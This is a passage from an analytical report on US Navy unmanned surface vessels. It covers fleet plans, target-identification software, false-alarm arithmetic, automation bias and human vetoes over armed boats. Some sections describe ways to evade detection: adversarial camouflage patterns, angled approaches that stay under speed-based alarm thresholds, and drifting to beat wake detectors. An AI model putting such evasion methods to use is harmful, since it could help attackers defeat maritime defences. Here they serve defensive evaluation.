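Operations expose problems that no test planner thought of, but they are a poor way to measure identification errors because in ordinary service nobody goes back to establish what every contact was. Aiken's example, unmanned vessels working with communications balloons as part of a radio network, was also low-risk. After a few months of this, sailors would know whether a boat stays in position and keeps its link working, but they would have learned nothing new about whether to let it shoot, and Aiken didn't claim otherwise.

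On the same panel, John Tammen, a retired rear admiral working for Northrop Grumman, welcomed the use of unmanned systems "beyond surveillance". His example was the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft, working with Northrop Grumman's unmanned Triton. Even in this vendor's example, the Triton still does surveillance, and the weapons are on the P-8, which can carry torpedoes and missiles.

### Commanding many vehicles

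Plaks had also talked about swarms of as many as 1,000 vehicles, and said that human command and control would be critical to managing them. A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. If each vehicle needs one decision an hour and each decision takes a person one minute, a thousand vehicles keep about 17 people busy without a break. That assumes the questions arrive evenly. If the whole swarm meets the enemy at once, they arrive together. (The Joint Staff demonstration of 2025 that Galdorisi later described used three boats.)

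By 2026 officers were treating this as a problem of organisation. Captain Garrett Miller, whose group develops the Navy's unmanned surface vessels (USVs), announced three new USV divisions at the Surface Navy Association's symposium that January. *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in April he told the Sea-Air-Space conference to expect more than 30 medium USVs in the Indo-Pacific and thousands of small ones. The Navy then had about four medium USVs, and officials expected it to have more than 30 by 2030.

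Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations and the Navy's most senior officer, told reporters in San Diego in February 2026 that he needed a robotic and autonomous systems "warfighting commander" within each carrier strike group, though "we're not there yet" (Defense Daily, *Navy Mulls New Robotic And Autonomous Warfighter Role To Integrate Drones*). He reasoned that one unmanned system can rarely complete a mission alone, so the Navy has to combine several into packages that a commander can request, and then work out how to control them (Ceder, 2026, *Sailors need to see themselves in fabric of new warfighting instructions*). Caudle said the new officer would know how to run these packages to get the results the strike group commander wants (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Navy had been discussing the idea for two weeks.

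Such an officer could become the named person who answers for what the machines do, which would meet part of Galdorisi and Volner's demand. But Caudle's reported remarks were about coordination, so it is unclear whether this commander could authorise a shot or would only make sure that the right boats were in place when someone else did.

Naval aviation has been more explicit about who gives the orders. Vice Admiral Douglas Verissimo, who commands the Navy's air forces, is studying how to add large unmanned aircraft to carriers. The Australian Naval Institute's *Managing the US robotic fleet* describes the aircraft as wingmen for crewed fighters, directed by people in a cockpit, on a ship or ashore.

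### Five thousand nautical miles

In October 2026, Caudle spoke at the Trans-Regional Seapower Symposium in Venice. Referring to what unmanned systems had achieved in Ukraine, he challenged anyone to "go try pulling that off" across 5,000 nautical miles of ocean, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

The Rampage, a 14-foot unmanned boat made by the American company HavocAI, has a range of 150 nautical miles and a top speed of 15 knots, according to Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*. A crossing of 5,000 nautical miles (about 9,300 kilometres) is 33 times that range and would take two weeks at top speed, even with enough fuel. So either the boats must be much bigger, which makes them more expensive to lose, or another ship must carry them. Rear Admiral Douglas Sasse, who directs the assessment division on Caudle's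 staff, had given a similar warning at Sea-Air-Space in April, saying that something that worked in the Red Sea "may not translate over to the Pacific", according to Breaking Defense.

Caudle was talking about the time and effort of getting there, but distance also makes it harder to keep a person involved. Many ship-to-ship radios need a nearly clear line of sight. An antenna 4 metres above the water on a boat and one 25 metres up on a ship lose contact at roughly 29 kilometres. If a balloon carries a relay 300 metres up, the boat can reach it from about 80 kilometres, which is why Aiken's balloons are attractive. Farther out, the boat depends on satellites or a chain of relays, and an opponent can attack both.

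Communications may be the concern that changed least over the decade. Curtin complained in 2016 that designers neglected them, and in 2022 Andrew Mara, who moderated Plaks's panel, put them first in his list of risks. A rule that a person must approve every shot is only as dependable as the link to that person, and designers must decide separately what a boat should do when the link fails.

Caudle suggested at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the Navy's new frigate might at first serve as a command ship for robotic systems, according to Defense Daily's *Caudle*. A crewed ship nearby would make the link to those systems shorter and harder to jam, but it would also give the enemy one obvious ship to sink, which is the problem in Shephard's title.

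### What the fleet has yet to learn

Some speakers gave priority to fielding unmanned systems in large numbers. At the Combined Naval Event in May 2025, Rear Admiral Michael Mattis, who led a US naval task force in Europe and Africa, said that the Navy "must get to autonomous systems at size and scale". *Low-cost. Attritable. No Regrets* (Eisenberg, 2025) takes its title from his slogan, which was about buying cheap systems for short-term use rather than as a lifetime investment. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.) He meant regret over lost equipment, but a cheap boat that sank the wrong vessel would also cause serious regret.

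Captain Colin Corridan, then acting director of the Navy's Disruptive Capabilities Office, spoke on the same panel. He had listened from a command centre in Bahrain as captains came under fire from Houthi drones. He saw the danger as being too slow, and warned that the whole ocean might soon be "a weapons engagement zone".

Caudle has been more hesitant, though he also wants a larger unmanned force. He has said the Navy is not yet a full hybrid fleet because its concepts for deploying unmanned systems are too fragile. At Sea-Air-Space in April 2026, he said the Navy's biggest constraint was "integration and adoption by the fleet", not technology (Fabey, 2026, *Navy League 2026*). That February, he told the Associated Press that even a commander who knows about a new capability may have a staff that doesn't know how to ask for it or use it (The Independent, *Navy leader wants to move faster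 and leaner*).

Caudle's diagnosis is persuasive for carrying cargo or keeping watch, but less so for firing. Whether the technology can tell a fishing boat from a threat is still an open question, and the Navy can't resolve it by buying more boats.

Vice Admiral Scott Conn, who set the Navy's warfighting requirements, argued in 2022 for giving sailors the tools and letting them report back. The Navy now has an organisation for this. In April Caudle was still "thinking through" a development centre for unmanned systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy considers new Warfighting Development Center for robotic and autonomous systems* (2026), and later in the year the Navy opened one in Virginia. The centre will run tests in realistic settings, write tactics and help to certify new systems for the fleet, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*.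 "This is just day one," said its first commander, Rear Admiral Melvin Smith. The centre opened ten years after Galdorisi's slides asked for early work on how unmanned systems would operate alongside crewed ones.

### Officers, engineers and vendors

The laboratory staff mostly asked what a machine would do and whether its operator would understand it. Officers were more concerned with getting enough machines and fitting them into the fleet, and vendors with new capabilities.

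The vendors have the most obvious stake. Insitu, a drone manufacturer, hosted the panel on which Mattis and Corridan called for faster buying. The published account of that panel comes from the office Corridan led, which exists to speed up acquisition. *Seapower*, which covered the 2022 and 2024 panels, is the Navy League's own magazine.

The laboratory also had a stake. A backup slide in Galdorisi's presentation describes its funding as "analogous to industry", with sponsors paying for much of its work project by project. Another is titled "We Make Unmanned Vehicles Smarter". Galdorisi was therefore recommending what his employer supplied when he told his audience to spend less effort on vehicles and more on the software inside them. He may well have been right, and the Defense Science Board had made a similar point in 2012.

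Concern about machines making life-or-death decisions has almost disappeared from the reported discussion. Galdorisi devoted whole sections to it in 2016 and 2018, while the officers' reported remarks of 2025 and 2026 are about scale, integration, command and distance. This is limited evidence of a change in thinking, because a long paper has more room for doubts than a journalist's few quotations from a panel, and the speakers changed from laboratory staff to admirals with a fleet to run. But none of the later speakers is on record answering Galdorisi's question, so they seem more likely to have set it aside than settled it.

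Navy leaders also haven't settled what unmanned surface vessels (USVs) are for. In April 2026 Caudle called moving food and spare parts "a major use case" for them, and said the Navy was about to deploy its first medium USV with the *Theodore Roosevelt* strike group. Four medium USVs had already spent five months in the Indo-Pacific in 2024, but as prototypes. On 14 October the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the strike group had sailed with a USV. "Imagine having more guns out there," he said, though Shephard noted that the Navy had not disclosed which vessel it was or what it carried. Two weeks later Seck (2026) wrote in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* that key questions remained about how the Navy plans to use them.

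## Identifying a target at sea

A navy needs to know how often an armed boat's software would mistake a fishing boat for a threat before deciding how far the boat should act alone. Navies seldom publish such figures, but civilian researchers in navigation and port security have tested similar software, and their results from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of what it can do.

### From an echo to a label

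A surface vessel needs several sensors because each one misses something. Radar shows where a contact is and, over successive sweeps, how it is moving. It works in the dark and without the contact's cooperation, but a fishing skiff and a small attack boat can return much the same echo. A camera shows what kind of boat it is but gives only a rough distance, and an infrared camera does the same at night by detecting heat. Many ships also broadcast their name, type, position, course and speed over the *automatic identification system* (AIS). International rules require AIS only on passenger ships and on vessels of more than 300 gross tons, so the lack of a signal from a small boat is little help in identifying it.

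A *classifier* labels the objects in a camera picture. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the boats. In a new picture, it draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class and a *confidence score*, such as "fishing boat, 0.87". Engineers choose a cut-off score, similar to a radar's detection threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it.

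The software then has to work out which radar track, which broadcast and which box belong to the same boat. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a system that does this, which they tried on a ship off Zhoushan in eastern China. It first compares every AIS report with every radar track and calculates how far apart they are:

D = √[(Δlatitude/σ₁)² + (Δlongitude/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

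Each Δ is the difference between the two readings, and each σ is roughly the error the designers expect in that reading. They set σ₁ at 0.005 degrees, so two positions about 550 metres apart from north to south are one unit apart. The system doesn't pair a report with a track if D is more than 3. It picks the set of remaining pairs with the smallest total distance, then merges each pair into one position, giving radar less weight at long range, where it is less accurate. Finally, it looks for a box in the camera picture at the matching bearing and distance. If these steps succeed, the operator sees a single contact with a name, a course and a picture.

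In open water, the system matched boxes to the right contacts 96.5% of the time. The rate fell to 80.4% in ports and anchorages and to 74.9% in narrow channels, where ships often cross in front of each other. These figures may be optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose different matching settings for each kind of water. A wrong match attaches one ship's name to another ship's picture, so a missile boat could be given a ferry's name.

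Radar also helps the software follow a boat from one picture to the next. *USVTrack* (2025) presents recordings that an unmanned boat made on inland waterways. When the researchers added radar to camera tracking, the software swapped boats' identities less often.

### Waves, small boats and unfamiliar ships

Cameras have difficulty picking out a small hull against water, and some detectors come to rely on the boat's wake, which is easier to see. According to *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026), such detectors can miss slow or stationary boats and report boats where there are only waves, reflections or the trail of a vessel that has moved on. An attacker could exploit this by drifting with the engine off.

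Distance is a problem too. In a 2026 competition that Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, describe, teams had to find vessels and navigational objects in infrared images. Nearly two-thirds of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the teams had only 704 training images. The winning entry scored 0.49 out of 1 on a strict measure that penalises badly placed boxes, and 0.83 on a more forgiving one. It combined six models and took about 100 seconds to process each image, in which time a 40-knot attack boat would travel two kilometres. The organisers' own basic detector handled about 32 images a second but scored only 0.31. (The most useful single change that any team made was to correct inconsistent labels on the wind turbines in the training images.)

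Attack boats are also rare in public photographs. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, trained three detectors to guard a port from the shore, using a collection of 25,262 images, only 261 of which showed unmanned surface vessels (USVs). The detectors still found undisguised USVs 91–96% of the time and classified them correctly 84–96% of the time, although the test seems to have included only a few dozen USV images.

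A classifier does best in a place it has been trained on. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes one trained on 220 pictures from a single marina camera. About 95% of its detections were real boats, and it found about 90% of the boats present. A patrol boat's background changes constantly, so its classifier can't count on this advantage. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a detector trained on everyday objects scored 58% on ship images, compared with 91% after extra training on ships.

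A ship classifier can fail when it is tested on a different collection of images from the one it was trained on. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) reports on models that sort radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The images come from synthetic-aperture radar, which satellites often carry, not from a boat's navigation radar. When the researchers trained the models on one collection and tested them on another, the model with the highest overall accuracy got 64% of the ships right by calling almost everything a cargo ship. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, 0.3% of the fishing boats and none of the tankers, for an average of 33% across the three classes. Labelling every image "cargo ship" would give the same average. Swapping the two collections gave averages between 29% and 46%.

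Low confidence scores can warn an operator of such failures only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the labels scored at 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors in general, explains that calibration often breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, leaving high scores on wrong labels or low scores on right ones. Recalibrating is difficult without labelled pictures from the new conditions, which a boat arriving off an unfamiliar coast won't have.

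Calibration also can't recover detail hidden by the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on street scenes with added fog. Recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately. The same is probably true at sea. A recalibrated classifier might correctly show 60% where it used to show 90%, which is a good reason to hold fire, but the crew still wouldn't know what the boat was.

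### False broadcasts and disguises

AIS is not a dependable way to identify ships. Any transmitter can claim to be any vessel, because the system has no way to authenticate the claim (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*).

Ships can also broadcast false positions unintentionally, because an AIS transponder takes its position from GPS, and a strong enough fake signal can mislead every GPS receiver in the area. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. They looked for groups of ships that seemed to jump at least five kilometres off course, exceed 60 knots or sail over land. They found 31 areas where this happened repeatedly, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where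 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground months later after a spoofing incident.

These false positions can mislead target recognition. A ship whose broadcast puts it ten kilometres from its radar track may be lying, but in the Black Sea or the Strait of Hormuz it may well be a victim of someone else's interference. Software that treated every mismatch as suspicious would flag many innocent ships in the waters where a navy is most likely to be nervous. AIS data can show that something is wrong but can't establish who is responsible, as *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) also cautions.

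Attackers can also interfere with camera identification. To test printed patterns designed to confuse a classifier, Reifschneider added them digitally to pictures of USVs. The patterns hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts when the attacker knew the detector or its family, and in 5–8% when the detector had an unfamiliar design. In 420 attempts, they never made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. Hiding from the camera isn't much use if the port also has radar, because a radar track with no matching picture is itself a warning.

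Old-fashioned disguise is more effective. Houthi forces have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with converted fishing boats, and some attack boats have carried dummies to look crewed. A classifier that labels such a boat "fishing boat" is in one sense correct, but the label doesn't reveal the threat. Decoys do the reverse, making a harmless boat look like a threat, and cameras are no better at telling them from real threats.

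### Type, status and intent

A small wooden boat with an outboard motor and two figures aboard might belong to a fishing family, or to a militia whose members fish on most days and take orders from a navy on others. The figures might also be dummies and the hull full of explosives. The boat's type is the same in all three cases, and no photograph shows its status (whom it works for) or its intent, so more training pictures won't help a machine tell the three apart.

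Crews therefore infer intent largely from conduct, and Reifschneider tested whether software could do something similar. His method takes a boat's class from the camera and its motion from radar, then checks whether boats of that class normally move that way near a port. It flags a boat classed as a pleasure boat if it travels faster than 21.9 knots or closes on the protected site faster than 10.9 knots. He set these limits from ordinary traffic so that each check would flag about 5% of innocent encounters.

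No recordings of real USV attacks are publicly available, so Reifschneider simulated them. He took the AIS track of a real, harmless boat approaching a port and, at a chosen distance, replaced the rest of the track with a simulated run at the target. On direct runs at 15–20 knots that began within four nautical miles, the closing-speed check flagged 94–95% of the boats labelled as pleasure craft, while the speed check flagged about 12%.

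An attacker who knows the limits can stay under them. A boat doing 20 knots at 60 degrees to the direct line closes at only 10 knots (20 × cos 60°), and the two checks together flagged 27% of these approaches. This slows the attack, since staying under the closing-speed limit from six miles out takes at least 31 minutes. If the boat turns toward the target in the last mile, the checks usually flag it with about half a minute to spare.

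The checks also flagged 12.3% of real encounters with pleasure boats that attacked nobody. Attackers head straight for a harbour at 20 knots, but so do people in a hurry. Reifschneider says his method is for deciding which contacts deserve attention first and isn't a basis for attacking them autonomously. A port can set the limits from years of local traffic, but a patrol boat in new waters would have to guess them.

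### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly raise false alarms if hostile boats are rare. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through a strait and two of them are hostile. The classifier catches 95% of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it flags 1.9 of the two hostile vessels and about 10 of the 998 innocent ones, so the chance that an alarm is right is 1.9 ÷ 11.9, or 16%. In general, if *h* is the share of vessels that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent vessels that it flags,

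**chance that an alarm is right = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)**

The table keeps the same strait and the same 95% catch rate and changes only *f*.

| Innocent vessels flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,500 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 95.2% |

The last row reaches the 95.2% threshold for firing, which comes from weighting a wrongful attack 20 times as heavily as a missed threat. No maritime test described here comes close to that threshold. Reifschneider's two checks together flagged 4.9% of innocent encounters. At that rate, they would raise about 49 false alarms in the strait, and about 4% of all alarms would be correct. If all the innocent vessels were pleasure boats, about 1.5% of alarms would be correct.

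For surveillance, however, the classifier in the first row is excellent. It flags about 12 of 1,000 vessels for a closer look, and a vessel it does not flag has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile.

The result also depends heavily on how many boats are hostile. If 100 of the 1,000 vessels were hostile, the same classifier would raise 95 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. Good intelligence, or an order that has cleared civilian traffic from the area, can therefore make an alarm more reliable than a better camera would. But *h* is always an estimate, and people tend to raise it sharply the day after an attack.

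### What a second look adds

A second sensor can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the strait, the odds that a vessel is hostile start at 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. An alarm is 95 times as likely from a hostile vessel as from an innocent one (95% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 95, giving 95 to 499, the 16% already calculated. A second independent alarm from an equally good sensor multiplies the odds by 95 again, giving about 18 to 1, or 94.8%, just short of the threshold. However, requiring both alarms reduces the share of hostile vessels caught from 95% to about 90%.

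Real sensors often make the same mistakes. In Reifschneider's test, the speed check raised 21 false alarms, and the closing-speed check also raised a false alarm in 16 of those cases. If the checks had been independent, they would have overlapped in about one case. If the two sensors in the strait shared false alarms to the same extent as the checks in the test, the second sensor would repeat about 7.6 of the first sensor's 10 false alarms. A second alarm would then raise the chance that the first was right from 16% to only 19%.

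Both of Reifschneider's checks use the same track, so some overlap in their errors is expected. A camera and a radar should share fewer errors, but they will still share some. A young man racing his speedboat toward a warship for fun looks odd on every sensor aboard. An enemy who chooses both a boat's appearance and its route will try to fool the camera and the radar together.

Looking again with the same sensor helps less than it seems to. Thirty video frames of a boat in the same glare are closer to one look than to thirty. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated observations for AIS. Their software checks whether a broadcast comes from the ship it names by comparing the small hardware quirks that every radio transmitter has with earlier recordings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method that judged bursts of signal one at a time scored 0.899.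 A test that accumulated evidence over 50 bursts scored 0.956, a useful gain but a modest one for that many bursts. With its alarm level set in advance, the 50-burst test caught 88.8% of unknown transmitters and wrongly rejected 5.3% of genuine ones.

A second look is most valuable when it changes the conditions of the first. An unmanned boat has no crew to lose and can move to put the sun behind it, approach the contact, or radio the contact and watch whether it turns away.

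### The Joint Staff demonstration of 2025

In a US Joint Staff demonstration in 2025, three boats combined several of these steps at sea by recognising simulated threat vessels and moving to intercept them. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* reports that Maritime Tactical Systems (MARTAC) supplied the boats and Turbine-One supplied the recognition software. The boats patrolled in zigzags between set points, and when they intercepted a contact they overtook it and held formation around it.

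Accounts differ on how much human control was involved. Ocean News and Galdorisi's article for AFCEA both call the swarming "fully autonomous". According to MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, one operator controlled the three boats, was "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", and directed them to swarm a target. Perhaps the operator gave a general order and the boats worked out the manoeuvres. But "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" describe different roles, so the published accounts don't establish who decided to intercept.

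The demonstration showed that the early steps can run aboard small boats, but none of these accounts gives the error rates, the number of runs or the weather. If no innocent boats were present, the demonstration couldn't test whether the software would mistake one for a threat, which is the error that matters most in the strait. It is also unclear whether Turbine-One had trained the software on pictures of the same threat boats. The organisers had decided beforehand which boats were threats, so the software had to recognise them but didn't have to judge anyone's intent.

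Most of the people describing the event want more like it. Galdorisi, in *U.S. Navy Pushes ‘Edge of the Envelope’ to Enhance USV Autonomy*, concluded that this kind of autonomy "is not just a concept, it is field ready", which goes well beyond the published evidence. MARTAC has an obvious commercial interest. In July 2025 the Joint Staff directorate that sponsored the demonstration selected the company as one of ten from more than 150 submissions to receive funding in the 2026 financial year, according to Defense Advancement's *Maritime Tactical Systems Selected for U.S. Joint Staff J7 Warfighting Lab* (2025). The funding is for an 82-foot unmanned vessel that would carry supplies and perform "kinetic" missions, which usually means missions that use weapons.

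The shipbuilder HII helped to deliver two small unmanned interceptors to the US Marine Corps in December 2025. According to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*, HII claims that the autonomy software has spent 12,000 hours at sea across more than 30 craft. Like the autonomous hours that the US Navy reported in 2021, these hours are mostly evidence that the software can steer. The design can connect to a targeting network that helps to recognise contacts, and HII says that later versions could carry out strikes.

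## Human supervision, trust and lost communications

A navy that doubts its classifier can have a person supervise it. How much this helps depends on how well that person can tell wrong labels from right ones in the time available and over whatever link to the boat still works.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about a machine, and reliance is acting on its output. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as confidence that a system will be reliable in its intended use. The two usually go together, but a watch officer who distrusts a classifier may still follow it because she has no time to do anything else.

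*Calibrated trust* means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. The ship-matching software tested off Zhoushan was right 96.5% of the time in open water and 74.9% in narrow channels. An operator who relied on it to the right degree in open water would be relying on it too much in a narrow channel if she didn't adjust.

People who rely too much on a machine miss its mistakes, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. They may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). People who rely on it too little ignore correct warnings, or redo the machine's work by hand and run out of time. Rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is called *algorithm aversion*. Relying too much or too little can kill people, so increasing trust isn't a sensible goal for a navy.

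"Trust" also covers several different judgements. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word to mean that something is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A boat that hits everything it aims at is reliable and capable, but many commanders would prefer one that often holds fire because a ferry is nearby, even though it may look less reliable as a weapon.

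### Experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents used the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

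Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Some of the advice was right, however, so switching was not always a mistake. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of good switches rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

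The respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently, but a follow-up suggests that they might.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In the roughly half of those rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

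That is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the test three years after the public did. They also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing. Calibrated trust should vary in this way, provided that the description is true.

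Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. This interpretation is doubtful because the figure seems to count many cases where cadets already agreed with the advice as rejections. If about half the rounds contained correct advice, a 45% rate would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. But cadets who were usually right to begin with would often have agreed with correct advice already, so they would have had no reason to change their answer.

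Neither survey experiment tested errors of omission, in which an operator stops watching because the system shows no alerts. In both, participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The supervisor of an armed boat will usually see the machine's label first, so automation bias may well be worse at sea than in these experiments.

Better software could make the problem even worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who sees 300 correct labels in a row gets no practice at catching errors.

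In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 maritime professionals and students a simulated assistant for avoiding collisions. The respondents viewed it mildly favourably and mostly disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. Several feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves, and others raised concerns about jamming and false GPS signals. The assistant always gave correct advice, so the survey can't show whether respondents would have caught a mistake.

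### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people aboard. Iranian fighters used the same airport. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which connects radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner from soon after take-off.

The data were largely correct, showing an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator reported a military code associated with the F-14 fighter, and the label "F-14" spread through the combat information centre. Navy investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the airline timetable but failed to spot the flight, which had left late. As the aircraft came closer, operators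 called out that it was descending and speeding up toward the ship, though the recorded data show it was still climbing.

The crew radioed warnings and got no reply. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them. The captain authorised two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and everyone aboard it died.

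Aegis displayed a civilian code and a rising altitude for the airliner but didn't label it as one. Kahn and colleagues therefore give the system too much credit when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft and that the crew rejected its output. The large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to work that out from a changing number on a small display during a gunfight. The crew also had reason to fear waiting, because an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors aboard the USS *Stark* the year before. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had judged the airliner to be no threat.

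### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a land-based air-defence missile system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. The friend-or-foe system, which sends an aircraft a coded signal and waits for the right reply, didn't identify the Tornado as friendly. The battery's main communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had. They had about a minute to act, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

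On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the organisation defaulted to automated settings. The crews were largely doing what the Army had trained them to do, which was to react quickly and trust the system.

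As in the strait with two hostile boats, Patriot units in Iraq had to pick out a few threats from many other contacts. The Defense Science Board later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, which gave Patriot radars perhaps millions of chances to see a friendly aircraft, while the units engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even a very low misclassification rate was therefore likely to produce an error eventually.

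Together the accidents show why having a person in the loop isn't enough. The *Vincennes* crew overrode good data with their own mistaken interpretation, while the crew in the Tornado case accepted a bad classification. Telling crews to trust their systems more might have helped the airliner but not the Tornado, and telling them to trust less would have had roughly the opposite effect. Both crews needed a reason to doubt the label given to that particular aircraft, and enough time to check it.

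### How much time there is

Suppose a boat heads straight for a ship at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the ship's sensors detect it 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) away. The crew wants to decide whether it is a threat before it comes within 500 metres. The boat will take 328 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, to cover the 5,056 metres to that point. That gives the crew enough time to point a camera at one boat, call it on the radio and watch what it does.

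If six boats come at once and one operator has to judge them all, each gets about 55 seconds. If she takes them in turn, the sixth is only about 1,340 metres away when she first looks at it properly. Some of the time also goes on other things:

| Use of time | Seconds left |
|---|---|
| Detection to 500 metres | 328 |
| 30 seconds to establish the tracks and send them to the operator | 298 |
| 60 seconds for the boats to respond to a warning | 238 |
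| 10 seconds for a weapon to reach its target | 228 |
| Shared among six boats | 38 each |

The deductions are illustrative, and a good crew would do some of these things at the same time. But if the six contacts were alarms from the earlier classifier, which are right 16% of the time, on average about one would be hostile, and the operator would have 38 seconds per boat to find it.

The incoming missile in the earlier example leaves far less time, about 82 seconds if it flies at 306 metres a second. If an officer takes 30 of those seconds to understand the situation, the missile comes 9 kilometres closer. The six boats don't justify automatic guns such as Phalanx, which navies use against missiles, because the navy could instead assign a second operator, detect the boats farther out, or keep armed craft away from crowded water.

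### When a veto is real

A veto is useful if the person stops a larger share of the wrong shots than of the right ones. Suppose a machine proposes 21 shots, each at the 95.2% threshold, so that 20 are right and one is wrong. As before, a wrongful attack weighs 20 times as much as a missed threat. Let *c* be the chance that the supervisor stops the wrong shot, and *b* the share of right shots that she also stops. Her vetoes save 20 × *c* on average and cost 20 × *b*, so the veto is worth having when

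**c > b**

Even a mediocre supervisor can pass this test. If she stops half the wrong shots and a tenth of the right ones, she prevents a loss of 10 and causes a loss of 2. But for a supervisor who approves everything, *c* and *b* are both 0, so the veto adds nothing. A supervisor who can never answer in time is equally useless. She stops every shot, right or wrong, if the boat needs her approval to fire, and none if it fires unless she objects.

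For *c* to exceed *b*, the supervisor usually needs information that the machine lacks. She might have spoken to the boat by radio, or have an intelligence report about a fishing fleet. If her screen shows only the machine's label and score, she has almost no basis for disagreeing. She also needs a weapon she can still stop, and commanders who won't punish her for stopping it. Hepworth and colleagues find related requirements in earlier definitions of "meaningful human control": trained operators, clear information, time and means to intervene, predictable machines and a system of accountability.

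A navy can measure *c* and *b* by including contacts whose identity it knows in exercises. Approval records alone are not enough, because an operator who approves all 500 of 500 recommendations may have an excellent machine or may have stopped checking. It would also help if operators recorded their own judgement before seeing the machine's label, as in the aircraft experiments, although 38 seconds per boat may not be enough time.

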